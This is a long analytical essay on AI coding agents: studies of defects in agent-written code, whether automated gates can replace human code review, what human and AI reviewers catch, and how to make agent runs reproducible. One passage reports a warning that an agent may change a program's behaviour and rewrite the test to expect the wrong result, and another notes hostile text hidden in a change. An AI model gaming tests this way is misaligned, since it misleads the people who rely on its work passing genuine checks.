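Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line of code that agents and people added to 182 public repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. They identified the later commit, if any, that changed or removed each line, and classified that commit by purpose, such as bug fix, new feature or revert. Overall, later commits replaced agents' lines about as often as people's, but corrective commits replaced agents' lines at a 49% higher rate (95% interval 5% to 112%). After 180 days,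 bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

For reverts alone, the estimate was 42% higher for agents' lines than for people's, but the interval ran from 43% lower to 3.5 times as high. That is not a reliable difference, so a study that counted only reverts would have missed the difference in bug fixes.

Security flaws can stay in the code for months without causing an incident, so reverts are a poor guide to them. Xia and Miller ran a security scanner on the files before and after each commit and found that agents introduced high-severity warnings at 1.51 times the human rate per line. Some warnings will be false alarms, but there is no obvious reason for those to be so much more common in agents' code than in humans'.

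Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found almost the opposite in older data, from December 2024 to July 2025. A pattern that suggests a security weakness appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. The study searched for a short list of text patterns in three programming languages, and the differences were negligible per line of code. Rates for individual agents ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, whose pull requests were about eight times as large as the others. The mix of agents and the size of their changes could therefore explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

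Revert rates also differed between agents. Kraishan counted reverts within 90 days of a merge for 11.5% of people's changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's, while Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. These rates are far above Vercel's 1.7%, and the method probably explains part of the gap. Kraishan looked for commits with a revert-style message that touched the file a pull request had changed most. Reverting a different change to the same file could therefore count against the wrong pull request, and code rewritten without a revert-style message isn't counted. Revert rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies counted in the same way.

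Code can also become harder to maintain without failing. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. The most common problems they introduced were "code smells", awkward structures that make later changes harder, and the analysis tool rated many of these "critical" or "major". The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether agents write worse code than people. Developers rarely revert a change because of code smells, which instead slow down later work.

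Finally, revert and incident rates leave out faults that nobody at the company notices, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it or record it as an incident. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, describes one such problem on Anthropic's main website that irritated paying customers.

### Stability across the industry

Evidence from outside the four companies is mostly about using AI to write code rather than about skipping review. DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, has more than once found a link between AI use and less stable delivery. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) cites an earlier DORA estimate of a 7.2% decline in stability, which DORA thought might come from larger batches of changes. The next edition, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025),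 drew on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) noted that the link with instability remained in that edition, even though the link between AI use and the amount of work delivered had turned positive. DORA's findings are based on people's reports about their own teams and predate the current models.

More recent measurements are mixed. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes the vendor's own 2026 data from its customers' systems, where AI adoption was associated with 242.7% more incidents per pull request and 54% more bugs per developer. If that is right, each change became more than three times as likely to cause an incident, a far worse result than Honeycomb's. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) covers more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs on CircleCI's service from August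 2026. The success rate on main branches had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing broken main branches sooner.

The Faros report and Confident Commit can both be right, because incidents come from faults that no test caught, and test results on the main branch don't reflect those faults. The Faros report may also describe an earlier period, when oversized changes and broken builds were a bigger problem. Confident Commit says these problems had eased by autumn. Both companies sell products for the problems they measure, and neither reports separate results for reviewed and unreviewed changes.

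Xia and Miller address the question of review most directly. For each project, they estimated how much faster later commits replaced agents' lines than people's, then tested whether six project features could explain the differences between projects. Only the share of pull requests merged without review had a statistically significant effect. Each increase of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with about 6% more replacement of agents' lines relative to people's.

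This result is a weak basis for a policy. The interval for the effect only just excludes zero, and all six features together explained 6% of the variation between projects. The measure counts lines replaced for any reason, such as adding functionality, not just lines that were wrong. Projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways, or may be young and change quickly. Still, the result is independent evidence, and it points in the opposite direction from the companies' reports.

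### A trial that would settle the matter

A company with a working gate could measure the effect of skipping human review by randomly assigning each change the gate approves either to merge at once or to wait for a person's review. Both groups would then contain about the same mix of dead-code removal, styling and riskier edits, so any later difference in revert or incident rates would come from the review or from chance.

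Authors must not be able to choose which group their changes go into. If an author asks a colleague for a review anyway, the change must still be counted in its assigned group, or selection bias would return. Reviewers shouldn't see that the gate has already approved a change, since they might then read it less carefully. The company would follow every change for at least six months and count reverts, incidents, later bug fixes to the same lines and new security warnings. Whoever decides which change caused a failure shouldn't know which changes a person had reviewed.

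The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a rare failure rate *p*, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 24/*p* changes. At Vercel's rate of 0.39%, that is about 6,000 per group, which would take 30 weeks of pull requests even if every one were low-risk. Incidents are much rarer. If 0.2% of ordinary changes cause an incident and RADAR's rate is a fiftieth of that, each group needs 600,000 changes. Meta, at its peak volume, could land enough changes for both groups in about eleven weeks, but reviewing half of them at 15 minutes each would take 150,000 hours. Later bug fixes are a more practical outcome to measure. If 3% of changes need one, 800 changes per group are enough to detect a doubling.

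Randomly assigning individual changes to human review or automatic acceptance would miss the effects of review on the team. Reviewers with fewer changes to read may examine the risky ones more carefully, and engineers who stop reading each other's code may lose track of how the product works. To measure these effects, a large company would have to randomly assign whole teams and wait several months. A smaller company could at least keep sending a random few per cent of the gate's approvals to a person and record every fault the reviewer finds.

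## What human reviewers catch, and where their time goes

A trial that counts reverts, incidents and bug fixes tests only one purpose of review, catching defects. In the earlier login example, a one-line edit is meant to keep customers logged in for 30 days instead of one. A reviewer might notice that the number is in the wrong unit, so that logins would expire after 30 minutes. The reviewer might also ask whether the company wants month-long logins at all, given that some customers share a computer. Reading the change also teaches the reviewer where the login rules are, which will help the next time logins break. Approving it makes the reviewer answerable for the decision along with the author.

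### Which of these jobs software can take over

Software can already find many faults, but judging whether a change is wanted is harder. An agent can compare a change with the request behind it, as Spotify's and Intercom's review agents do, but the request may itself be a mistake. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that a model reviews the code it is given and rarely detects a requirement that nobody wrote down. Phamous and colleagues distinguish agreeing on what to build from confirming that it works, and argue that most changes to a mature product need only confirmation. That is plausible for a new button colour, but the login change could be a bad idea even if its code is perfect.

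Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes a similar division of work. Claude handles style, routine bugs and tests. Lawyers decide how much legal risk to accept, specialists read security-sensitive code, and product managers and designers contribute their sense of what makes a good product.

People disagree more about whether software can spread knowledge of the code. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can write explanations and summaries at every merge, more reliably than a busy colleague would. The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison quotes, thinks some of the slowness of the old process was useful. To change another team's storage code, an engineer had to read it and ask questions, and both sides found out whether they still agreed about how the system worked. A generated summary can't help them do that unless somebody reads it, and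 an engineer with nothing to approve has less reason to read it.

The Claude Code team also considers shared understanding one of the two main purposes of review. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team claims in a post that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That was true of most large programs before agents existed, and it matters more whether someone understands the part that has just failed.

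Software can't be held accountable for a change. Osmani argues that nobody can page a model at 3 a.m., so whoever clicks "merge" owns the result, and Wang gives the Claude Code team's rule as "You land it, you own it". A company can easily name an owner for every change, because owners don't have to read the changes they own. But an owner who never read the change can only organise the repair, and may be unable to explain why the code was written that way.

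### Faults that people catch and agents miss

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 real bugs from 98 public repositories. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people had found the other half later. Each AI reviewer received the pull request as it stood when it contained the bug, without being told there was one. In its top five comments, the best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those found later. A review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97.

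A team that replaced its reviewers with this agent would therefore have missed about a fifth of the bugs they caught, while adding the agent would have caught nearly two thirds of the bugs they missed. These two figures are more useful than the paper's headline comparison, in which people catch 50%, the agent 71.9% and both together 82.1%. People score 50% because the researchers built the benchmark with equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed. The 82.1% adds the missed bugs that the agent caught to that 50%, and nobody observed people and agents working together. The benchmark also doesn't count false alarms or bugs that nobody has found yet.

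Combining human and model review may add less than their separate results suggest. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received a review written by a language model before doing their own. The developers found more minor problems, but they did not find a greater number of serious ones or save any time.

The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two private repositories at a large company. Only 22.8% of the bugs in these private repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public ones. Finding the rest of the private bugs required knowledge of other files, the project or the program's behaviour while running. That difference explained only a fifth of the drop. The private code was absent from the models' training data, so familiarity with the public projects may have raised the scores on those. Most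 companies' code is private, so the lower scores are the better guide for them.

Yang and colleagues also report that people did relatively well on maintainability problems and badly on severe bugs. The way they collected the bugs could produce this pattern by itself. They counted a bug as caught if it came from a review comment and as missed if it came from a later bug report. Customers report crashes but not confusing code, so most maintainability problems can only enter the data as problems that people caught.

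In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) had Claude agents read 4,176 comments by one team's twelve reviewers and turn the recurring complaints into 57 checks. The agents then applied the checks to about 500 pull requests from the previous six weeks. They found about 700 problems, 71% of which no human or bot had raised.

| Kind of problem | Raised by people or bots | Raised by people |
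|---|---|---|
| Needs judgement, such as simultaneous access to the same data | 75% | 43% |
| Style | 32% | 22% |
| Missing tests | 14% | 9% |
| Detectable by an automated script | 10% | 5% |

The judgement figures are probably too high, because the agents could see the review comments while deciding what counted as a problem. The low figures in the other rows are less worrying than they look, because programs can check style and test coverage on every change. Reviewers were also inconsistent. The median reviewer raised about 20% of the problems in the changes they read, and in 65 cases a reviewer objected to something in one change but let it pass in another. Since 92% of the pull requests had exactly one human reviewer, the result of a review depended heavily on who the reviewer was.

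Few of the missed problems seem to have caused trouble. Claude could trace 345 of them, and later fixes touched the same lines in 20 cases. About 17 would be expected at the rate for other new code in the same pull requests. Some changes had only two days of follow-up and none had more than 42, which is too short to show the slow damage that poor structure does. But if reviewers spend much of their time on objections that have no visible effect, a company can lose many of those comments without seeing more bugs.

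### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed the tests

The evaluation group METR tested how much a reviewer's standards add to automated tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) had four maintainers of three well-known Python projects judge 296 agent-written patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each patch. The averages in the post imply that they would have merged nearly 40% of the patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

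The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the agents' acceptance rate by 0.68, which gives a little under 60%, and summarises this as roughly half of the passing patches being unmergeable. With 47 patches, the 68% could be off by about 13 points either way, so the adjusted acceptance rate could be anywhere from just under 50% to about 70%.

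Agents from late 2026 would probably do better. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each agent had one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would. The study still shows why a gate that relies on tests alone accepts code that maintainers don't want. It also shows how much human verdicts vary, since these maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted.

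### Reviewers with too much to read

Before Vercel automated its low-risk approvals, 52% of approvals had no comment, and reviewers approved 18% of pull requests within five minutes. Phamous and colleagues go too far in calling mandatory review "theater" on this evidence, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in a ten-line change has no reason to comment and may need only two minutes. It is more telling that a person approved the change that caused the incident, an edit to the site's redirects, even though it was labeled HIGH.

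Automatic approval cut each reviewer's load from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. The wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. Reviewers raised security concerns in 27.2% of high-risk reviews, up from 6.3%. Phamous and colleagues attribute this increase to engineers having more time for each change.

Another explanation is that Vercel's gate also began to post a comment on each pull request with its risk label and the reasons for it. A reviewer who has just read the word "authentication" is more likely to write about security. The post describes the 261 changes behind the 27.2% as coming from "stage 2". If that means the second phase of the rollout, people still had to approve every change then, and the rise came before the workload fell. A security concern also isn't necessarily a real flaw. And careless reviewers don't seem to have become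 more careful, since the share of high-risk changes that people approved with little sign of scrutiny barely moved, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

An eye-tracking experiment also found that reviewers can spend longer on code without reading it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026), 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones had the label. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by as much as 60% on one complex passage. The length of their eye movements, which shows how closely someone reads, didn't change, though several said they had been more thorough with the labelled code. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many the participants found, so it isn't clear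 whether the extra time was useful.

Developers worry most about misplaced trust. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes a workshop on reviewing AI-written changes that span several files, where problems of trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous".

A small example shows how quickly reading time runs out. Research that Monperrus cites puts reviewing at 10% to 15% of developers' working hours in large organisations, or about an hour a day. Khojah and colleagues gave participants up to ten minutes for files of about 77 lines, which they had simplified so that each could be read alone. At that pace, a 150-line change takes about 20 minutes. The share of changes that a team can read properly is

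(reviewers × minutes per reviewer) / (changes × minutes per change).

If ten reviewers each have 60 minutes a day and reading a change in full takes 20 minutes, they can read 30 of the day's 120 changes, or 25%. If the rules require a person to approve every change, each one gets five minutes, enough to read about a quarter of it at the same pace.

If a gate sends only the riskiest fifth of changes to people, those 24 changes take 480 minutes, and the remaining two hours are enough to read six of the other 96. If the agents' output then triples and the gate still sends a fifth, the 72 risky changes need 1,440 minutes, and the team can properly read only 42% of them. A gate therefore delays the point at which reviewers run out of time, but as output grows, the team has to keep lowering the share it reads or make the changes smaller.

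### The case for ending code review

Monperrus draws the most radical conclusion from this shortage of time. The paper presents no new experiment. Its argument has three premises:

1. Agents can serve every goal of review (finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes) more cheaply than people.
2. If agents write the code and people must review all of it, the review gives no real assurance and can't keep up.
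3. Human review costs as much as ever, while its benefit shrinks as agents improve. The cost already exceeds the benefit for most changes.

An agent's approval should therefore be enough for ordinary features, bug fixes and updates. Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

The evidence that agents can do all of a reviewer's work is good for style and partial for defects. Monperrus cites agents' scores on SWE-bench, where they fix more than 70% of the issues. But METR's maintainers found that passing those tests was not enough, and fixing a known bug is a different task from spotting an unknown one. When Yang and colleagues tested agents directly, the agents missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Monperrus admits that a team could also lose the informal conversations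 that spread its culture, and suggests pair programming and mentoring instead. These would use up some of the time saved by ending review.

The claim that human review can't keep up is the best supported, as the example of ten reviewers shows. But it justifies reading fewer changes, not skipping the important ones. The claim that review gives no assurance is weaker. Monperrus writes that people rubber-stamp agents' code because real scrutiny takes too much effort, but the source cited for this dates from 2015, long before coding agents. Vercel's figures suggest that many reviews are shallow, but half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark are there because a reviewer caught them.

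Monperrus makes a claim about cost without estimating how much a human review catches after an agent has finished. Whether the claim holds depends on that amount, which differs between a spelling correction and a change to a payment system. The paper also calls agents' reviews "deterministic", but their results vary from run to run.

Monperrus anticipates the objection that the writing and reviewing models share blind spots, and proposes using several different models, with specialised ones for security. Monperrus also concedes that no full defence exists against hostile text hidden in a change. Another objection is that only people can judge whether a change fits the system's design. Monperrus answers that design documents and separate architecture reviews do this better than reading one change at a time. That is reasonable, provided that somebody notices when hundreds of small changes have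 moved the code away from the documents.

Osmani argues that review has become more important because agents have made code take less effort to write, while understanding it takes as much effort as before. A colleague who writes a change can explain what they were trying to do and which alternatives they rejected. An agent usually discards its reasoning, so the reviewer, who may be the first person to look at the code, has to work out its purpose. Osmani cites figures from Faros in which the median review took 441.5% longer after teams adopted AI heavily, and 31.3% more pull requests merged without review. As a partial remedy, Osmani proposes having agents attach a log of their decisions to the pull request.

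Osmani and Monperrus disagree less than their titles suggest, since both leave high-risk changes to people. Osmani also says that the practice of reading every line is over, and would have people focus on changes that could do serious damage and spot-check the rest. Willison writes that reading every line was never the most effective way to check a change. Osmani and Monperrus differ over ordinary changes. Monperrus would let agents approve each other's work, while Osmani thinks a person should keep looking at some of it, because several models can confidently give the same wrong answer. Osmani makes an exception for a programmer working alone on a product with no users, who can reasonably let AI review almost everything.

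### Reading before the merge, after it, or not the code at all

If people can't read everything, a team has to choose what they read and when. Forms of review differ in which faults they catch and how long a fault can do damage before they catch it.

| Form of human review | What it catches best | When it catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Each change before merge | Faults visible in the change, and changes nobody wants | Before customers are affected |
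| Each change after merge | The same | Hours or days after the merge |
| A random sample | Common kinds of fault, and a gate that is getting worse | Often weeks later, for rare faults |
| Everything accepted that week | Duplication, and small changes that add up to a large one | Up to a week later |
| The specification and tests | Wrong or missing requirements | Before the code is written, or before it merges |

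Review after the merge, which Meta allows for some changes, means that engineers don't have to wait for a colleague before merging. It suits changes that are easy to undo, but not changes that delete or expose data. It also removes the pressure on reviewers, because an unread change no longer holds anybody up. A team therefore needs a deadline for these reviews and a count of the changes still waiting.

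Sampling is a poor way to catch individual faults. The ten reviewers in the example could read 30 of the 480 low-risk changes that merge each week. If 1% of these changes contain a fault and a reader notices one fault in four, the reviewers will find one about every 13 weeks, and more than 60 faulty changes will merge in that time. Sampling is useful because the team chooses the changes at random, so the sample is representative of what the gate lets through. A sudden run of faults in it is a reason to tighten the gate.

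In a weekly review, reviewers would have to look at the combined difference between Monday's code and Friday's, one part of the product at a time, because reading 480 changes at 20 minutes each would take 160 hours. They could then notice three copies of the same function, or a new login system added through eight changes that each looked harmless. By Friday, however, other changes may depend on a bad change, which makes it harder to remove.

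Reviewing the specification moves human review to the start of the process. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone and ships about 40 pull requests a day. Chen writes detailed plans, leaves 20 to 30 agents to carry them out for hours, and has largely stopped reading the code, although an automated gate still checks it. A colleague who read the plan for the login change would see "30 days" and could object before any code existed. Chen has no large team and no decade-old system to protect, so the example provides little evidence of whether the method works for a company like Meta.

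A written specification can also give an AI reviewer information that isn't in the code. No reviewer, human or machine, can tell that a discount should be 10% and not 15% unless somebody has said so. In the experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs planted in short Python functions, such as a leap-year mistake, in every run. When spotting a bug required knowledge of the business, four AI tools working without a specification found it anywhere from never to always, depending on the bug and the model. These rates are rough because each experiment used only five functions.

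People who read the tests instead of the code need to look hardest at tests that the agent has changed. Osmani warns that an agent may alter a program's behaviour and then rewrite the test to expect the new, wrong result, so that everything passes. One safeguard is mutation testing, in which a tool deliberately breaks a line of the program and checks that some test fails. This reveals lines that the tests run but don't check. But if the specification and tests both omit a case, such as what happens to a month-long login when the customer changes their password, reviewers have to think of it themselves, whether they read the tests or the code.

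## Making an accepted change reproducible

A reviewer who looks at a change after the merge often wants to run it again. Suppose an agent has sped up the image compression program, and a colleague doubts the gain. The colleague could try to repeat three different things:

- *Rebuilding* means making the same program from the accepted code.
- *Rescoring* means running the same test on that program and getting the same score.
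- *Regenerating* means giving the agent the same task again and getting the same change.

People use "reproducibility" for rebuilding, rescoring and regenerating, but the three differ greatly in difficulty. Rebuilding is achievable because a compiler given identical files and settings does almost exactly the same work each time, and engineers can remove the remaining differences, such as a time stamp inside the finished file. Rescoring is statistical because running times vary a little, so a colleague can only expect a score within some range of the old one. Regenerating usually fails because an agent makes hundreds of small choices, and each one affects those that follow.

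Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured the difference between rescoring and regenerating. Their agents had to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that no agent saw. Each of six agent-model pairings ran 52 times with the same prompt, data, budget and machine type.

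When the researchers reran a delivered program from scratch, its score came within about 0.0002 of the recorded one. Programs from repeated runs of the same agent and model varied about fifty times as much, with a typical standard deviation of 0.0107. This was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst agent-model pairings. A team comparing two agents on the same model with three runs each would have ranked the weaker agent higher 28% to 44% of the time.

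The variation did little harm to anyone who only wanted a better program. Every run that obeyed the task's data rules improved on the starting code, and keeping the best of three such attempts raised the typical score by another 0.0081. A team that has saved a good program doesn't need the agent to write it again. A repeatable score also doesn't guarantee that the gain will last. The delivered programs kept only a third of their gain on flights from the following year.

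### Why the same agent writes different code

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, but its output can still differ between runs on the same input.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the success rates of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread, and it cut one model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. Two runs on the same issue often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and ended in different solutions.

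Overall scores hide much of this variation, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail when the same model attempted them twice at temperature 0.

Newer models can score more consistently. *EvoWeb* (2026) repeated its whole evaluation three times and found a standard deviation of 0.004 for Claude Fable 5, against about 0.025 for the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. But a consistent score doesn't mean that the agent wrote the same code each time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that very different runs can end in the same score, so close agreement may only show that the scorer is stable. In an extreme case from *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests improvements to qualities such as speed, one agent's improvement score was zero in all five runs.

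Part of the variation at temperature 0 comes from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which changes with load, affects the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes a post in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identifies this changing load as the main reason hosted models give varying answers.

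The rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), these near-ties are common in reasoning models. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%) changed. An agent calls its model many times in a run, and if each of 40 calls independently had a 2.5% chance of changing, about 64% of runs would have at least one changed call.

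Engineers can remove this source of variation if they run the model themselves. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical outputs from a small model by making the order of additions independent of the batch, with an overhead of about 61.5%. The widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang now have modes that do this. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek built the same property into its model's software with little overhead.

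The existing modes also don't always keep results identical. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked whether results changed when the server changed the batch, split a long prompt differently or reused earlier work. Three of the four configurations they tested passed every check with one small model, but all four failed some comparisons in every category with another. They then built a server that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, though it is slower than the standard modes.

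A customer of a hosted model controls none of this, and the model itself may also change. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the model names and agent versions, but the hosting services chose which build of each model answered and kept no record of it for them. Some services also route each request, such as to a smaller model when the request looks easy. Once a provider retires a model whose weights it never released, nobody outside the company can run it again. The manual for *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, therefore treats rerunning a prompt next month as "a new experiment".

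The agent's environment changes as well. A web page the agent read on Monday may have different text on Friday. A package manager, which installs outside libraries, may fetch newer versions of them. The agent may have saved notes in its memory after the first attempt, so the second starts with a hint.

### Agent-written projects on a clean machine

Rebuilding is possible, but agents often leave out something the rebuild needs. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) had three agents each write 50 programs in each of four languages and told them to list every outside package at an exact version. They tried to run each of the 600 programs in a clean *container*, an isolated environment that held only Ubuntu Linux and the language's basic tools.

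The share of programs that ran at the first attempt depended heavily on the agent and the language. For Claude Code, it was 96% in JavaScript, 86% in Python, 36% in C++ and 18% in Java. For Gemini, it was 32% in Python but 80% in C++. The agents then saw the error messages and had up to ten attempts to fix their programs, after which at least 94% ran for every combination of agent and language. Most repairs took one to three rounds. In an earlier study by the same group, *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), people repaired the programs by hand, which took 15 minutes on average.

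Many failures came from assumptions about the machine. Of Claude Code's 32 first-attempt failures in C++, 28 involved a system library that the agent had assumed was already installed. An engineer's computer often has such libraries, so the same program might have run there.

A program that runs today can change later if the packages it depends on change. If a Python project lists only the data-analysis package pandas, the package manager also installs five packages that pandas needs. Unless somebody pins their versions too, next month's build may contain different code. On average, JavaScript projects ended up with 11.4 times as many packages as the agent had first listed.

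Vangala and Malik also had Claude Code write each program three times. It never listed the same set of packages all three times for any task. They conclude that a security team's approval of one version's packages doesn't carry over to the next version. That is right when the program is written again, but each of the three programs can still be rebuilt if the team saves its package versions.

These figures come from new programs written for an empty machine. An agent editing a mature product usually works in a repository where people have already listed the packages and automated the build, so its changes probably rebuild successfully more often than these programs did.

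### What each remedy fixes

A team can remove most of these causes in six steps, though each step leaves something open.

1. Pin the model and the tools. The team records an exact model version, not a name such as "latest", along with the versions of the harness, the prompts and the settings. A later upgrade then can't pass unnoticed as the same agent. Pinning doesn't control the build or routing behind a hosted model, and only a team with its own copy of the model is safe from retirement.
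2. Freeze the test data and the scoring program, and save a *hash* of each, a checksum that changes with any edit. With a matching hash, the colleague knows that the test is the same. The hash can't bring back a deleted file, so the team has to keep a copy. Somebody who can replace both the file and the hash can also hide a change, which is why auditors prefer signed records.
3. Lock the dependencies. A *lock file* lists the exact version and hash of every package, including packages that other packages need. It doesn't cover system libraries, and it can't help if a publisher withdraws a package, unless the team has stored its own copy.
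4. Build in isolation. The build runs in a container with a recorded hash and no network access, so a library that nobody listed causes an error at once. The container fixes the operating system and the compiler but not the processor, which matters for timings.
5. Start every run from a fresh copy of the code, without notes or history from other runs. Git's *worktrees*, a quick way to make separate working copies, are not enough, because they share one database, the route by which a solution leaked between runs in the Quran-recitation study. If the agent needs its memory, the team can freeze and save a copy of that too.
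6. Record what the model and the tools returned. An engineer can then replay the run without calling either again.

Recording model and tool responses comes closest to letting engineers regenerate a change. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each model response under a hash of the complete request, and each tool response under the tool's name and a hash of its inputs. During a replay, the harness gets the stored response whenever its request matches a stored one. An engineer can then see which web page or error message led the agent to an edit, even if the page has since disappeared.

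*The Log is the Agent* calls a successful strict replay "a proof that the run is reproducible", which is too strong. The replay shows that the harness does the same thing when it receives the same responses, but the model might answer differently if called again. *PACE* (2026), which describes a security layer for agents, uses stored responses for its replays and reports fresh model calls separately as a "non-deterministic replication". Despite its name, NovaFabric's "exact" replay mode runs nothing and only reports whether a run had a fixed environment and a random seed for every call. As *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes, a seed doesn't guarantee that a hosted model will return the same response.

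A replay also fails when the agent does something new. If an engineer changes the prompt to see whether the agent still makes a mistake, the agent may open a file that it never opened in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore requires a rule for handling requests that have no stored response, and requires anything the tools can modify to be reset. Recordings can also contain passwords or customers' data. *Chronicle* (2026), another replay tool, removes such data before it writes the recording.

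### Writing down the prediction first

People who rerun the same test on the same program can still disagree about whether the new score confirms the old one. They can avoid some of these disagreements by deciding before the rerun what result would count against the change.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, built this into an improvement loop that trains simulated four-legged robots to find their way through a forest. Their earlier loop, modelled on autoresearch, had drifted towards small refinements of its best version. In the new one, every experiment has an *experiment card*, a file with fixed fields that agents fill in at three stages:

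- Before training, the card gets the reason for the experiment, the predicted result and a statement of what would prove the prediction wrong. Nobody may change these fields once the experiment has started.
- During the experiment, it gets the location of the separate working copy, notes on the build and the scores.
- Afterwards, it gets the findings, their interpretation in a separate field, and the next open question.

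In one experiment, the loop added a reward for braking before a collision. The robot's score, a weighted average of its success rates in six forests from sparse to dense, rose from 83.0 to 85.6. A loop with a "keep if better" rule would have accepted the change. But the 2.6-point gain was below the 3-point threshold on the card, so this loop recorded the prediction as false.

A high bar was justified because, in an earlier round, evaluating the same trained robot again had changed its score by up to 1.4 points in either direction. The team's instructions were to get this below 0.3 before the new experiments began. The baseline of 83.0 also came from a single training run, while the 85.6 was an average of three.

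Zhang and colleagues ran the loop with and without an "oracle", a stored profile of one researcher's preferences that agents could consult. They froze the profile and turned off its learning before the experiments. The loop rejected 20 of 27 predictions with the oracle and 19 of 27 without it. The team concludes that the fixed structure is enough to stop the drift. But both versions used the cards, and the only comparison without them is the team's experience with earlier loops, so the experiment can't show how much the cards contributed. The records also leave out conversations between the researchers, which may have influenced what the loop tried.

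### One accepted speed-up, field by field

Suppose the loop has accepted a single edit to the compression program, which now reuses one block of memory instead of requesting a new one for each picture. The team timed the old and new versions in 20 pairs of runs. The new version saved an average of 0.60 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.40 seconds across pairs.

The average saving therefore has a standard error of 0.40/√20 ≈ 0.09 seconds. A colleague who times another 20 pairs will get an average with about the same standard error. In 95% of such repeats, the two averages should differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × 0.09 ≈ 0.25 seconds, so a second average between 0.35 and 0.85 seconds is consistent with the original result.

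The table lists what the team saved and what happens if any one item is missing. "Fails" means the colleague can no longer rely on the repetition, even if it happens to succeed.

| Missing item | Rebuilding | Rescoring | Regenerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers of the commits before and after the edit | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Lock file | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Container hash, compiler version and settings | Fails | Fails | Fails |
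| Copies and hashes of the pictures and the timing script | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Processor type and machine settings | Works | Fails | Fails |
| The 20 pairs of timings | Works | Fails | Works |
| Model version and sampling settings | Works | Works | Fails |
| Prompt, harness version and acceptance rule | Works | Works | Fails |
| Log of earlier trials and the agent's saved memory | Works | Works | Fails |
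| Recorded model and tool responses | Works | Works | Fails |

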